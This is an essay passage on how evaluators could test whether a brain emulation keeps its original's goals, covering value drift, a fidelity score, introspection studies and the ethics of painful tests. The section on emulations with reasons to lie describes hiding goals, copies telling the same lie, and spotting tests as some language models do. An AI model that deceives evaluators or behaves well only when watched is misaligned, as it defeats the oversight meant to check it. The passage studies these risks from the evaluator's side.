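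Defenders of uploading reply that organisers could upload many people, so that the decent ones could restrain the others, as people do now. The organisers could also choose the first uploads carefully, though they might have few candidates. A commenter on davidad's plan expects few people to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain, and thinks those who do will be unusual and possibly fanatical. Others answered that sane people have always risked their lives for causes they cared about, and that someone with a few weeks to live would have little to lose.

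Dearnaley's objection means that an evaluator has to ask separately whether the emulation has the original's goals and whether those goals are good, because an emulation with a dangerous goal may still be a perfect copy of the original.

Even if an emulation starts as a perfect copy of a person, its values may drift. People's values change over the decades, and many would not want their lives run by the person they were at 15. People usually approve of how their values have changed, which reassures some defenders of emulation, but this is weak reassurance because people judge the change by the values they have afterwards. Drift is more of a problem for emulations because they could run faster than a brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation would live through about 27 years in a day, so a test of its goals could be badly out of date the next day.

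Moving from a biological body to a simulation could also change a person's goals immediately. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after the move, and therefore suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload. For example, a chef whose virtual food has no taste may lose interest in cooking even if the copy is excellent.

Davidad thinks uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories. Such a person's values might hardly drift, but their goals could become absurd. For example, they could keep planning to visit a friend who had died, however often someone told them about the death.

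### Comparing a copy with the original

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes that an emulation of an individual should resemble the original brain more than any other brain. It doesn't require identical behaviour, because noise and chaos would make even two perfect copies diverge. It also describes a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell whether the original or the emulation is answering them. Friends would notice the wrong sense of humour, but they know only the motives the person let them see. A good imitation trained on years of the person's messages might also fool them.

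It would be more informative to give the original and the emulation the same choices, such as how much to give to charity or whether to break a promise for money. Let $A_{\text{copy}}$ be the share of choices on which the emulation agrees with the original. That figure means little without two others, the share on which other people agree with the original, $A_{\text{other}}$, and the share on which the original makes the same choice again a few weeks later, $A_{\text{self}}$. A simple score is

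$$F=\frac{A_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}}}$$

An emulation scores 0 if it matches the original's choices no better than other people do, and 1 if it matches them as well as the original does when asked again. If other people agree with the original on 60% of 200 choices, the original repeats 85% of them, and the emulation matches 80%, then $F$ is 0.8. Because of sampling error alone, the true score could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1, even if we treat the other two percentages as exact. With 2,000 choices, the range narrows to between 0.73 and 0.87.

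An average score can still hide a serious difference. An emulation that agreed with the original about food, music and money but, unlike the original, was willing to hurt someone for a promotion would have an excellent score. The evaluator should therefore report choices with serious consequences separately.

Mapping every synapse currently means slicing up a dead brain, so the original person would have to make the choices before the scan, and the emulation might remember them. The evaluator could guard against this by using more choices than a person could memorise, or by using decisions from ordinary life that nobody presented as a test.

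Researchers could practise this kind of comparison on flies. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a bias toward turning left or a preference for light. An experimenter could measure one fly's habits, map its brain, and check whether the simulation behaves more like that fly than like its siblings.

Linssen and Koene propose a much broader set of tests. Some compare simulated neurons with recordings of real ones on how much they fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, which neurons fire together, whether particular patterns recur, and how the network responds to stimuli. These tests can catch faults in the software. For example, simulating time in steps that are too large can make neurons fire in synchrony when they shouldn't. An evaluator could also halve the time step and repeat the choices about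 charity. If the emulation became consistently more generous, at least one of the two versions would have the wrong motives.

Other tests compare the emulation's abilities and memories with the original's.

| Test | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Peg board | Places pegs in holes, to test dexterity |
| Benton Visual Retention Test | Remembers an abstract figure after a delay |
| N-back | Watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter N places earlier |
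| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Sorts cards by an unstated rule and adapts when the rule changes |
| Tower of London | Plans a series of moves to reach a target arrangement |
| Personal memory | Recalls events from the original's life |

The emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene also include language, social understanding, professional skills and susceptibility to mystical experiences. They consider the whole set necessary but not sufficient.

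The main weakness of these tests for evaluating goals is that most of them measure what a person can do rather than what they want. Two people with very different goals could have the same Stroop score. The tests of planning and memory are still useful, because an emulation that failed them might make different choices from the original even if it wanted the same things. But the battery would also need tests of motivation, such as how hard the emulation will work for something and whether it stops when the result loses its value.

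### What people know about their own motives

A simulated person, unlike a simulated fly, could mention a goal that the evaluator had never thought of. Someone who plans to write a novel after retiring might do nothing about it for 20 years, so watching them would reveal little, but they could tell the evaluator about it in a few seconds. However, people are often wrong about why they do things.

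The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely than other students to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising them doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the word pairs as a reason and instead said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand.

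Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by inferring a plausible cause, as an outsider would. But they accepted that people know their own plans, feelings and what they are paying attention to far better than an observer does. This suggests that a simulated person's answer to "What are you trying to do?" deserves more trust than their answer to "Why do you want that?"

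But even a statement about a recent choice can be wrong. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs and on some trials had to explain the choice while holding the chosen photograph. On three of those trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned noticing only afterwards. The rest of the time, they accepted the wrong face and usually explained why they had preferred it. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

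The explanations for swapped faces were about as specific, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so an evaluator could not have told them apart by how sincere they sounded. People also overestimate their ability to notice a swap. Of the participants who had detected none, 84% thought they would notice if someone tried it on them. Choosing between two strangers' faces is a trivial decision, though, and people would presumably notice more often if the swap involved a choice that mattered to them, such as their spouse or religion.

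An accurate emulation would make the same kinds of mistakes as the original person. If the original missed three-quarters of the swaps and the emulation caught all of them over many trials, that would be evidence that the copy was inaccurate. A faithful emulation therefore probably wouldn't understand itself better than we understand ourselves.

The evaluator could at least check an emulation's explanations better than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it had influenced any one of them. With an emulation, the evaluator could return to the moment before the choice and rearrange the stockings. If the simulated shopper chose whichever pair was on the right in most runs, and praised its softness every time, the evaluator would know that softness was not the reason.

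### When an emulation has reasons to lie

A simulated person may also know the truth and hide it. The people asking the questions would control whether the simulation continued, how fast it ran and whether it had company, so the simulated person would have a strong incentive to give the answers they want. Linssen and Koene point out that psychologists can design tests to detect exaggeration and inconsistent answers, for example by comparing one half of a test with the other. These tests would catch carelessness and clumsy lying, but a person who had prepared a consistent story could pass.

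Questioning several copies of a simulated person separately would be a weaker check than questioning several unrelated people, because copies made from the same saved state would have the same secrets and the same reasons to keep them. If five unrelated witnesses each had a 30% chance of lying, the chance that all five would lie would be about 0.2%. But if one of five copies would lie, the others probably would too, and they might well tell the same lie without communicating.

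The emulation could also detect that it was being tested, as some language models do. Anyone who had agreed to an upload would expect tests on waking up. Directly after the upload, the emulation has had the least time to drift, but it also has the most reason to behave well. An evaluator could test it then and again months later, when it had settled into ordinary life, and compare the results. Resetting it to an earlier state would remove its memory of previous tests, but it could still guess that there had been some.

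Recordings of a simulated person's neurons might reveal that it was lying. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could access an uploaded person's memories and mental states comparatively easily, which would threaten that person's privacy. But they also say that researchers can't yet generally tell what spikes mean. An evaluator could record the emulation while it planned things it had no reason to hide, such as a birthday party, then look for similar activity that might indicate plans it denied having. This method is speculative, and the activity for a secret plan might look quite different.

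### Tests that could hurt the subject

Many of the best tests of motivation involve hunger, pain or fear. If a simulated person can suffer, those tests could harm them, especially if they are repeated. Running a test that causes ten minutes of severe pain 1,000 times would cause almost seven days of it in total. Resetting the person after each run would erase their memory of the pain, but they would still have felt it.

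Dearnaley proposes that an upload and all its copies share one vote and one unit of moral worth, so that nobody can gain influence by duplicating themselves. That seems fair for voting. But if 1,000 copies in pain mattered no more than one, an experimenter who had run a painful test on one copy could run it on 999 more without doing any further wrong.

Anders Sandberg proposed a more cautious rule in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), which is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A simulated mouse would get the protection we give to a laboratory mouse, and a simulated person the protection we give to people. Sandberg also points out that an experimenter could give a simulation perfect pain relief by blocking the activity involved in pain, without side effects. This would make many experiments more humane, but it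 would make it impossible to test how much pain someone will accept to reach a goal.

Others think a simulated person could not be hurt. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), they argue that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as simulating a star does not bend the space around the computer. They suspect that the computer's physical circuits would form many tiny, separate systems with almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

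*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that this contradicts functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. To a functionalist, a flawless simulation of someone in pain is in pain. Integrated information theory doesn't require living tissue either. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, on this theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were similar enough to ours. An emulation moved from an ordinary computer to such hardware would therefore become conscious, even though its answers to every question could stay the same.

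Asking the emulation can't settle whether it is conscious, because both sides expect an accurate copy to say that it is and to beg for a painful test to stop. An evaluator can look for its goals without settling that question, since an emulation could bring about outcomes and represent targets whether or not it felt anything. The evaluator still has to decide how to treat it. Someone who ran a painful test while 90% sure that simulations feel nothing would be accepting a 10% chance of torturing a person, which no ethics committee would allow in an experiment on living people. But Sandberg's rule could delay useful research to protect something that has no feelings.

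Gentler tests would avoid much of the conflict. To devalue a reward, the evaluator could let the emulation eat chocolate until it wanted no more, instead of starving it or making it ill. The evaluator could also offer it a choice between two pleasant things rather than between food and pain, and save recordings from each run so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat it.

The person being scanned could consent beforehand, but the emulation should also be able to refuse, since it is the one that would suffer. If davidad is right that early uploads couldn't form new memories, an emulation that agreed to a test in the morning would not remember agreeing by the afternoon, so the evaluator would have to keep asking for consent.
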